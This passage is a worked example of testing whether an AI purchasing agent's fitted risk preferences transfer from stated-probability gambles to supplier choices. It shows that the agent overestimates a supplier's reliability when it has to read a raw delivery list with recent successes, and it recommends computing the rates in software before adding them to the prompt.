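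| Dominated choices | 1 in 200 |

This is a good fit by every standard described so far. The agent values a 70% chance of $100 at $55, well below the gamble's expected value of $70, so the evaluator expects it to buy cautiously. Before the transfer test, the evaluator decides to count an average error above 10 points as failure.

Supplier B has delivered 14 of its last 20 orders in time, or 70%. In one version of the test the prompt states this percentage, and in the other the agent has to look through the list of deliveries. The table shows how often the agent chooses the riskier option, with 200 answers per question:

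| Certain profit from supplier A | $50 | $60 | $70 | $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT prediction | 78% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Plain gambles | 80% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| Purchases, percentage stated | 75% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Purchases, list of deliveries | 99% | 97% | 80% | 30% |

With the percentage stated, the predictions are off by no more than 4 points, so the change from gambles to purchases makes little difference. With the list of deliveries, the predictions are off by 50 points on average and fail the transfer test. The agent even picks supplier B in 30% of cases when supplier A guarantees $80, which is $10 more than supplier B brings on average.

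The agent's answer to the separate question about chances suggests a reason. It puts supplier B's reliability at 85%, and supplier B's last eight deliveries all arrived in time. With 85% in place of 70%, the fitted parameters predict that the agent will choose supplier B 100%, 97%, 79% and 31% of the time, which closely matches its actual choices. When the evaluator reverses the list so that the failures come last, the agent's estimate drops to 60%, and it chooses supplier B over a certain $60 only 1% of the time.

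The evaluator can report that this version of the agent, under the shop's prompt, is risk-averse when it knows the chances, but not that it buys cautiously. Telling the agent to be more careful would also make it turn down good offers whose chances it had judged correctly. The shop should instead have ordinary software calculate each supplier's delivery rate, add the figure to the prompt and run the transfer test again.
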